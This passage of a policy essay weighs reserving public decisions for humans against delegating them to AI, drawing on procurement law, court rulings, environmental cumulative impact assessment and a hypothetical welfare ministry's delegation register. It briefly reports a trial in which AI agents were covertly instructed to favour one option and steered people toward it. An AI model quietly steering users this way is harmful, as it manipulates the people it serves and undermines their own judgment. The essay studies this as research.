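American procurement law reserves an unusually broad range of decisions for the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 7.5* (2026) bars contractors from performing "inherently governmental functions". Its 20 examples include controlling prosecutions, commanding troops, and determining the content of regulations. They cover public policy as well as decisions about individuals, while rights to human review rarely extend to policy.

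But the rule was written to keep work away from contractors and applies to contracts for services, so it doesn't clearly stop an agency's own staff from leaving a reserved function to software. Federal employees have used AI for years to develop regulations, according to experts quoted in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). The rule's wording could also change. In June 2026, the government proposed rewriting much of its procurement law without saying when it would finish, as the law firm Wiley explains in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

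Colombia and Illinois have addressed Weizenbaum's two examples. In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of ChatGPT in a case about an autistic boy's medical costs. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. But it held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, so a judge's signature on a decision is not enough. It also told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines, which it did that December. The rule is hard to enforce because usually only the judge knows whether he made up his mind before consulting AI.

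In August 2025, Illinois forbade anyone to use AI for therapeutic decision-making but allowed it for administrative and supplementary support, according to the state licensing department (IDFPR) in *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). Orrick's *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) adds that this support may not include therapeutic communication with clients. The legislature passed the law unanimously, and violators face fines of up to $10,000, according to a separate IDFPR release. So the department can investigate a company even if its customers like the chatbot. The law's stated purpose is to protect clients from unqualified providers. That is a weaker basis than the non-delegable core has, because legislators would have less reason to keep the ban if a chatbot proved as good as a licensed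 therapist.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was not a treaty and set up no inspections, so neither country has to show the other that it is complying. It also left open how much AI may contribute in the minutes before the decision, for example by interpreting radar signals or recommending a response.

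### How reservations fail

Helping with a reserved decision can amount to making it. Under the American procurement rule, contractors may not determine the content of regulations or award contracts, but they may provide services that "relate to" developing regulations, and they may evaluate bids. Under the same rule, such help can come close to a governmental function, depending on how the contractor does the work. Tillipman's *Abdicated Judgment* raises a similar concern about AI tools that take on core evaluative tasks in procurement.

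The Center for Progressive Reform describes a case in which this seems to have happened. Officials used an AI tool called SweetREX to review more than a thousand sections of the US housing department's regulations, and reportedly to write every deregulation at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Humans still had the final decision, but staff had to justify in writing any disagreement with the tool, so objecting took more work than agreeing. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to use AI to draft enforcement actions while officials keep the final determination, according to the National Law Review. Whether this reserves the decision for humans in practice will depend on what those officials do with the drafts.

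Courts may provide some protection. In *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, Ascher reads one recent ruling, *Learned Societies*, as a warning that plans to outsource regulatory decisions to language models will not work.

Reserving a decision for a human can also become a formality if the person only signs off on work done by AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) lists roles that the law keeps for humans even if AI does the underlying work, such as a doctor signing a diagnosis or an engineer stamping structural plans. These rules keep a person in the role, but they do less to ensure that she uses her own judgment. In a trial cited by Pistillo and colleagues, people's AI agents were covertly told to favour one option, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. It is unclear how many would have chosen it anyway, but the result suggests that whoever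 prepares the options has a great deal of influence.

Pistillo and colleagues propose testing the people who approve reserved decisions by slipping in deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. Airport security does something similar, projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. The results may overstate how carefully people usually review, since people are more careful when they suspect a test. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone* instead recommends reserving particular stages of the work for humans, because people become complacent when they check a system that is nearly always right. In a housing case, for example, an official might have to write down whether two people live as a couple before the program produces anything.

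Even if people fully comply with a rule that reserves decisions for humans, the rule may cover less and less of public life. *An Illinois AI therapy ban* (2025), a blog post, notes that the state's law exempts peer support and religious counselling. People can also still tell a general-purpose chatbot about their troubles. Human therapists could therefore continue to conduct every therapy session while taking part in a shrinking share of the conversations people have about their troubles.

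Governments may also make more decisions when each one costs less. Huq observes that relying on machines lowers the marginal cost of using a state power, and that requiring a human makes the power harder to use. Southland's agency could recheck every housing claim monthly, which would be far too expensive with officials but cheap with software. The country would then make 12 million housing decisions a year instead of one million, and those reserved for humans would be a much smaller share of the total.

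### A whole domain or a share of every kind

Southland could instead require humans to decide a minimum share of each kind of case unaided. To compare the two rules, suppose that the country makes these decisions every year:

- a million housing claims, at 20 minutes each
- 300,000 disability claims, at an hour each
- 20,000 criminal trials, at ten hours each
- 5,000 child protection cases, at 40 hours each

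An official works 1,760 hours a year, as before.

| Rule | Cases humans decide | Share of all cases | Full-time officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve all trials and child protection cases | 25,000 | 1.9% | 227 |
| Reserve a tenth of every kind of case | 132,500 | 10% | 59 |
| Do both | 155,000 | 11.7% | 263 |
| Leave nothing to the program | 1,325,000 | 100% | 587 |

The minimum share covers five times as many cases with about a quarter of the staff, because most of the cases are short. It also keeps people in practice at every kind of decision, including the ordinary claims from which trainees learn. But a lottery would determine which defendants were judged by a human, and software would decide the verdict for the other 90%. A 10% quota therefore doesn't resolve the objection that it is wrong for a machine to convict people.

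The agency would have to choose the cases at random, since otherwise it could give officials the easiest ones. It would also have to make sure that the officials worked without AI, which is difficult when anyone can consult a chatbot on a phone.

If the agency starts rechecking housing claims every month, reserving trials and child protection for humans would still take 227 officials, but humans would decide only 0.2% of cases. Requiring humans to decide at least 10% of cases would take 267 officials instead of 59. That increase seems excessive if the purpose is to keep people competent, since Southland would need no more trained reviewers than before and a fixed number of practice cases would be enough. A minimum percentage makes sense only if the overall balance between human and machine judgment matters in itself.

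Southland could sensibly reserve a small area of decisions for humans and, in every other field, have humans decide a minimum number of cases without AI. It would then have to explain to some people why a human decided their case when a program would have done better.

### The case for a better machine

In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that the city gave in to pressure from residents and went back to human decisions, after which it found defective pipes at a far lower rate. Even if human judgment has a value of its own, relying on it here meant that some residents waited longer for safe pipes.

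A reserved domain could do the same on a larger scale. If the program gets 98% of cases right and people get 90%, reserving all trials and child protection cases for people would cause 2,000 extra mistakes a year. Some would put innocent people in prison or leave children in danger. A minimum share needn't do as much harm, because the agency can compare the official's answer with the program's before sending out a decision, which a full reservation forbids.

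Huq therefore proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The machine would have to meet common standards of performance, avoid flawed training data, and respect due process, privacy and equality. In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Cary Coglianese endorses this view and quotes Huq's argument that people are owed a better machine decision, not "a reliably unreliable human one". He repeats Huq's point that appearing before a powerful stranger can be humiliating, so being judged by a machine may be more dignified. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions.

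Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues for a duty to use AI where it outperforms people, and sometimes for a ban on human intervention. Lobel finds it odd that lawmakers insist more strongly on human involvement as the stakes rise, since that is when mistakes do the most harm. Aviation has done the opposite, allowing airliners to fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot.

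Lobel also supports automatically clearing the criminal records of people who qualify. This would help those who never apply, so automation can protect people who don't complain, as a reserved domain can.

Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on several measures besides accuracy, including how easily each can improve, whether anyone can trace their failures, and who is liable. This is much fairer than comparing a real program with an ideal judge, and it would rule out many badly designed rules that reserve decisions for humans.

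### What a better decision leaves out

Southland's program would fully satisfy Huq's right, even though humans judge only one housing claim in a hundred. A right to a better decision is another case-by-case right, so it doesn't address the aggregate loss. Lobel's duty applies to whole systems, but it could make the loss compulsory. If the law required an agency to automate each kind of decision as soon as a program did better than humans, Southland would have to take every step it now takes voluntarily.

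Huq is less opposed to reservations than this suggests. He considers several collective reasons for human decisions, including the diffusion of state power and the continued development of legal rules. He notes that a human judge can keep the purposes of a law open, while the designers of a supervised machine-learning tool must fully specify its goals. He concludes that these benefits can't support an individual right, because it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct an imbalance of power by exercising that right. But he accepts that human decisions can be a useful, though not essential, part of institutional design. A minimum share for training would be one such use.

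Huq thought machine decisions were unsuitable for questions with an ethical element, and Coglianese allows an exception for decisions that involve fundamental value choices. Huq was writing in 2020 about tools that make predictions from past data. Language models can now produce arguments on both sides of an ethical question, so a limit based on what machines can't do may not last.

A better reason to reserve some value choices is that Lobel's comparison requires a goal people already agree on, such as fewer crashes or fewer wrongful refusals. Southland can test whether a program decides housing claims correctly, but there is no agreed correct answer to how many decisions it should leave to programs. Reserving that question for people would not reduce measurable accuracy, and it would let Southlanders change their minds about delegating other decisions. They could still choose to delegate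 everything else, so they would also need the practice cases.

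## Cumulative impact assessment as a model

Southlanders would need to know how much they had already delegated before deciding what else to delegate, but each agency records only its own steps. Environmental law has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. In 1982 the American ecologist William Odum borrowed Kahn's phrase about small decisions to describe the loss of almost half the marshland on the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970. Hundreds of people had each drained or filled a small plot without anyone planning the overall loss, and no single plot mattered much to the birds and fish that lived there.

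Cumulative impact assessment is a way to detect losses like this one. Assessors evaluate a new project together with all past, present and foreseeable projects that affect the same thing.

### The American rule and its repeal

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued binding rules for these studies. The rules defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, no matter who carries them out. Such an impact could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time. So an agency could no longer justify a permit to fill one plot of marsh just by saying that the plot was small.

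The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative impacts from the Council on Environmental Quality's rules in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order on which the council had based its rules, and the council concluded that it had no power to keep any of them. It received about 108,000 comments but did not change its conclusion, according to its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026). Agencies must still obey the act, but each now follows its own procedures. In its guidance, the council tells them to avoid the concept of "cumulative" impacts when they revise those procedures, according to *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025).

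The Supreme Court has also made it easier for agencies to look at projects one at a time. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, allowing companies to drill more of it and send it to refineries on the Gulf Coast. The federal board that approved the railway had studied the effects of building and running it, but had not fully analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The court held, by eight votes to none, that the board had done enough. It said that agencies need not assess other projects that are separate in time or place, and that courts should largely defer to agencies on how far their reviews extend.

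The case was about effects up and down a supply chain, not cumulative effects, but Kranz and Perls think it puts in doubt whether courts will require a cumulative analysis if an agency's own rules don't. The judges assumed that other agencies would study the drilling and refining. Kranz and Perls object that the court gave no evidence for this, and that some of those projects may be exempt from review. A week after the judgment, the Interior Department approved the expansion of a Montana coal mine that exports its coal to Japan and South Korea. It said it didn't have to analyse the effects of burning the coal because it had no control over the burning.

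Under *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), an older Supreme Court precedent that still stands, an agency with several related proposals pending at once must consider their combined effect on a region. This rule is much narrower than the 1978 definition. It would not have applied to Southland's welfare ministry, which automated one benefit every few years and so would never have had two proposals pending at once. Some states, including California, still require a full cumulative analysis under their own laws.

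### The European route

The EU still requires developers of large projects to assess the projects' environmental effects, including how these add to the effects of other existing or approved projects, under a directive that dates from 1985. A 2001 directive also requires public authorities to carry out a strategic assessment of many plans and programmes, such as those for transport or energy, while they can still choose between alternatives.

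Developers can't avoid an assessment by splitting a project into pieces that are each too small to need one. In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland, which had required assessments of peat extraction only on sites of at least 50 hectares. Companies had extracted peat from many smaller sites, Ireland had never assessed a peat project, and its bogs kept shrinking. The court held that a country can't set thresholds by size alone and ignore the cumulative effect of projects that fall below them.

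The Habitats Directive requires an authority to consider a project's effects on a protected natural site "in combination with other plans or projects". The authority may normally approve the project only if it is sure that the site will not be harmed.

A strategic assessment would suit a ministry that published a ten-year plan to automate its benefits. But Southland's ministry never had such a plan, so there would have been nothing to assess. A law modelled on the 2001 directive would have to require the plan as well as the assessment.

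### How an assessment works

Suppose a river carries 100 million litres a day in a dry summer, and its trout need 60 million. A farm that takes one million litres lowers the flow by 1%, which no fish would notice. A cumulative assessment of a new farm's application would go roughly like this:

1. Choose what to protect. Assessors usually pick a few things that people value and that someone can measure, in this case the trout.
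2. Set a baseline, such as the river's summer flow before the first farm took any water.
3. Draw boundaries in space and time. These should cover the whole river, not just the stretch beside the new farm, and enough years to include a drought.
4. List the past, present and foreseeable actions. Thirty farms already have licences, 15 more have applied, and a company plans a bottling plant that would take five million litres a day.
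5. Estimate the combined effect. Together they would take 50 million litres and leave 50 million. The true effect on the trout could be worse than the sum suggests, because shallow water also gets warmer.
6. Compare the result with a threshold. The trout need 60 million litres, so the river can support only 40 million litres of licences.
7. Attach consequences. The authority could refuse the bottling plant and some of the farms, cut everyone's allowance, or make them store water in winter.

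The threshold turns a vague worry about the river into a limit on the next licence. Applicants can still argue about who should get the remaining ten million litres, but they can no longer each treat their own share as harmless.

### What goes wrong

The baselines used to measure losses tend to shift. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured later losses against them. Someone who begins work when 20 farms already use the river may take 80 million litres as its natural flow. A fall to 60 million then looks like a loss of a quarter, although the river has lost 40% of its water.

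A second problem is that the project's promoter often prepares the assessment or pays for it. The promoter of the thirty-first farm has little reason to look for a problem that the 30 neighbouring farms mostly caused, and can't make their owners share data. The Canadian researchers Peter Duinker and Lorne Greig argued in 2006 that cumulative assessment in their country was failing partly because it was tied to the approval of individual projects. The American guidance of 2025 goes further in this direction by urging agencies to prioritise documents prepared by project sponsors.

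Many assessments also have no threshold for acceptable total damage, so an assessor can add up every effect correctly without giving anyone a reason to stop a project. Applicants can use the total to their advantage by comparing their own contribution with it, because the worse the existing damage is, the smaller any addition looks. For example, the operator of almost any power station can describe its carbon emissions as a tiny fraction of the world's.

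### The Blueberry River First Nations

One court has held a government responsible for the combined effect of many separate permits. The Blueberry River First Nations live in north-eastern British Columbia. In 1900 their ancestors joined Treaty 8, an agreement with the Crown that protected their rights to hunt, fish and trap, except on land the government "took up" for purposes such as settlement, mining and logging. The Crown also promised they would be as free to hunt and fish as if they had never signed.

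The province went on to authorise wells, pipelines, roads, logging, farms and dams in the nations' territory. Their lawyer, Giltrow (2022), writes in *Court Remedy Enables Reconciliation* that they warned the government for more than 20 years that the effects were accumulating. They sued in 2015 and asked a judge to stop an auction of 15 timber licences in the meantime. He refused, partly because he thought it wrong to deal with such a dispute one project at a time.

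In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), decided after a 160-day trial, Justice Emily Burke of the Supreme Court of British Columbia noted that earlier treaty rights cases had focused on single authorisations or specific rules. The Blueberry River First Nations argued instead that the whole pattern of industrial development had breached their treaty. By then, about 85% of the territory they claimed lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance, such as a road or a well.

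The province argued that it would breach the treaty only if it took up so much land that no meaningful rights remained. Burke set a lower threshold and found a breach because the combined effects had significantly diminished the nations' ability to hunt, fish and trap as part of their way of life. The province did have policies on cumulative effects, but it had no enforceable way of assessing them, and it had known about the nations' concerns for at least a decade. West Coast Environmental Law (2021), a Canadian legal group, summed up the province's approach as one of fragmentation, lack of accountability, unenforceability and delay.

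Burke ordered the province to stop authorising activities that unjustifiably infringed the nations' rights and to negotiate enforceable ways to assess and manage the cumulative effects, as the law firm MLT Aikins explains in *Blueberry River First Nation Wins Treaty Rights Case*. The province did not appeal. In January 2023 the two sides agreed to cap new disturbance from oil and gas at 750 hectares a year, about 0.02% of the territory. Companies can still drill, but every new site counts towards that shared cap. The province also agreed to reduce logging and set up a C$200 million fund to restore damaged land.

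A claim under NEPA could not have achieved this, because NEPA requires agencies to study harm but not to avoid it. An American agency could predict that a hundredth well would ruin a hunting ground and still approve the well. The Blueberry River First Nations won because the right belonged to a people, and because the Crown had promised by treaty to protect a way of life, which the province could not erode with individually lawful permits. Southlanders have no such treaty, so an association that wanted to sue over the ministry's automation would first need parliament to create a duty.

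### A register for a welfare ministry

Suppose Southland's welfare ministry pays three benefits. It automated housing benefit five years ago and disability benefit last year, and it now wants to automate student grants. An assessment of the grants program alone, like those under the EU's AI Act, finds it accurate and fair. A cumulative assessment would instead protect the ministry's ability to judge claims without the software.

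The ministry would begin with a register of every task it has delegated to AI. Each entry would give the date, whether the software flags, recommends or decides, and how many decisions it is used for each year. It would also give the number of those decisions that an official judged before seeing the software's answer, so that approvals made in forty seconds don't count as human judgment. The register would include decisions that don't concern a particular person, such as a definition of income that AI drafted. The ministry would treat all changes to one benefit as a single project, so it couldn't split them up and start a new count when the software moved from flagging claims to refusing them.

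The register might show the following numbers of claims judged by a human each year:

| Stage | Housing | Disability | Student grants | Share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 100% |
| After automating housing | 10,000 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 34% |
| After automating disability | 10,000 | 15,000 | 200,000 | 15% |
| After automating student grants | 10,000 | 15,000 | 2,000 | 1.8% |

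Next, the ministry would count its competent reviewers. It once had 150 for housing claims and now has 49, and it needs 38 for a bad year. At the present rate of decline, it will have too few in two years. Until last year it could have borrowed disability benefit officials, who know many of the same rules, but now their numbers are shrinking too. Separate assessments would easily miss this, because each could treat the other benefit's staff as a reserve.

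The ministry would also estimate how long it would take to return to human decisions. Housing claims alone need about 190 officials. Suppose each competent official can train three newcomers at a time, training takes three years, and nobody leaves in the meantime. The 49 remaining reviewers could bring the total to 196 in three years. If the ministry waited until the tenth year after automation, when it would have 16 reviewers, it would need six years. In the twentieth year, with one or two left, it would need twelve.

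Finally, parliament would set a trigger. It might require action if humans judged less than 10% of the ministry's claims, if any benefit had too few reviewers to handle a bad year, or if the ministry would need more than four years to resume human decisions. Automating student grants would cut the share of claims judged by humans from 15% to 1.8%, well below the 10% limit.

The ministry could still go ahead with the project if officials also decided a tenth of the claims for each benefit unaided. That would be 150,000 claims a year. If a disability claim takes an hour and a student grant 15 minutes, the work would take about 39 full-time officials, compared with 388 to decide every claim by hand. If the ministry didn't want to pay for the 39, it would have to ask parliament to vote on the whole register, not just on student grants. Parliament would then have to answer the kind of large question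 that Kahn's railway passengers never faced.

### Measuring delegation at Anthropic

Tasks such as drafting a policy or planning research don't come in cases, so counting cases doesn't work for them. Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of delegation in its own work by estimating how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the estimate, published in September 2026, was 26% for August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

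*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company is concerned about a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that leads by making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. This distinction is useful for a ministry too. An official who uses AI to find the relevant regulations is still judging the claim, but one who lets AI choose which facts matter may not be.

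The speed of the change suggests that delegation should be measured more than once a year. A ministry that published its register every February could have reported almost no delegation one year and found software leading a large part of its work the next. If Claude's share grew at a steady rate, it passed 10% less than two months before it reached 26%.

The estimate has the same weakness as any assessment by a project's promoter. It relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the software helps to measure how much people have delegated to it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

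But access alone doesn't let the public check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a related question, how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. Southland should insist on the same right, since its software supplier would probably raise the same objection about trade secrets.

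### Where the analogy is weak

A river's natural flow can serve as a baseline, but there is no natural amount of human judgment to use in the same way. If the ministry used the year before it automated housing benefit as its baseline, it would be treating that year's staffing as correct only because it came first. Officials were already following checklists and using calculators by then.

Burke's judgment suggests a way around this. She asked whether people could still hunt, fish and trap in a meaningful way, and didn't require the province to restore the territory of 1900. Similarly, parliament could ask whether the ministry can still check its software and manage without it. The answer depends on the people it has now, not on how many it had in some ideal year. This works well if human judgment matters as a safeguard, but anyone who thinks it matters in itself still has to say how much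 of it a country should have.

The unit of measurement is also open to dispute. After the ministry had automated only housing benefit, humans still judged 34% of its claims. But disability claims take much longer, so humans were doing 52% of the work measured in hours. A trigger set at 40% would have gone off under the first measure but not the second. Neither measure accounts for how much a decision matters to the person concerned. The ministry could publish several figures, but parliament would have to choose one for the trigger in advance. Otherwise, the ministry could pick whichever figure let it continue automating.

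Nobody has a full view of how much judgment has been delegated to AI. The welfare ministry's register leaves out courts, hospitals and banks. Environmental regulators have the same difficulty. In British Columbia, one ministry handled the rights to oil and gas while a separate commission issued the permits, and forestry had its own system. Kranz and Perls note that most American environmental laws deal with one source and one pollutant at a time.

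With software, an official may not be able to see what is happening even in her own area. Engin and colleagues point out that a regulator can require a system to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether it is. A national audit office could combine all the ministries' registers, since it already examines their accounts. It would need new powers to include private companies, and its staff would have to be able to recognise when human review is only nominal.

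The most important difference from pollution is that delegation often does good. A ministry may automate a benefit precisely so that claimants get better decisions. Engin and colleagues accept that a state also fails the public if it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives. If the student grants program beat officials by as much as the housing program does, each year's delay in automating grants would cause 16,000 extra mistakes.

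An honest assessment would therefore list the mistakes avoided next to the reviewers lost, without converting one into the other, because the mistakes affect particular students while the reviewers protect everyone who might need them. The ministry could reduce the trade-off by automating the grants but keeping a tenth of the claims for officials. It could compare each official's answer with the program's before telling the student, and have a senior official settle any disagreement. Most of the cost of keeping people in practice would then be their salaries.
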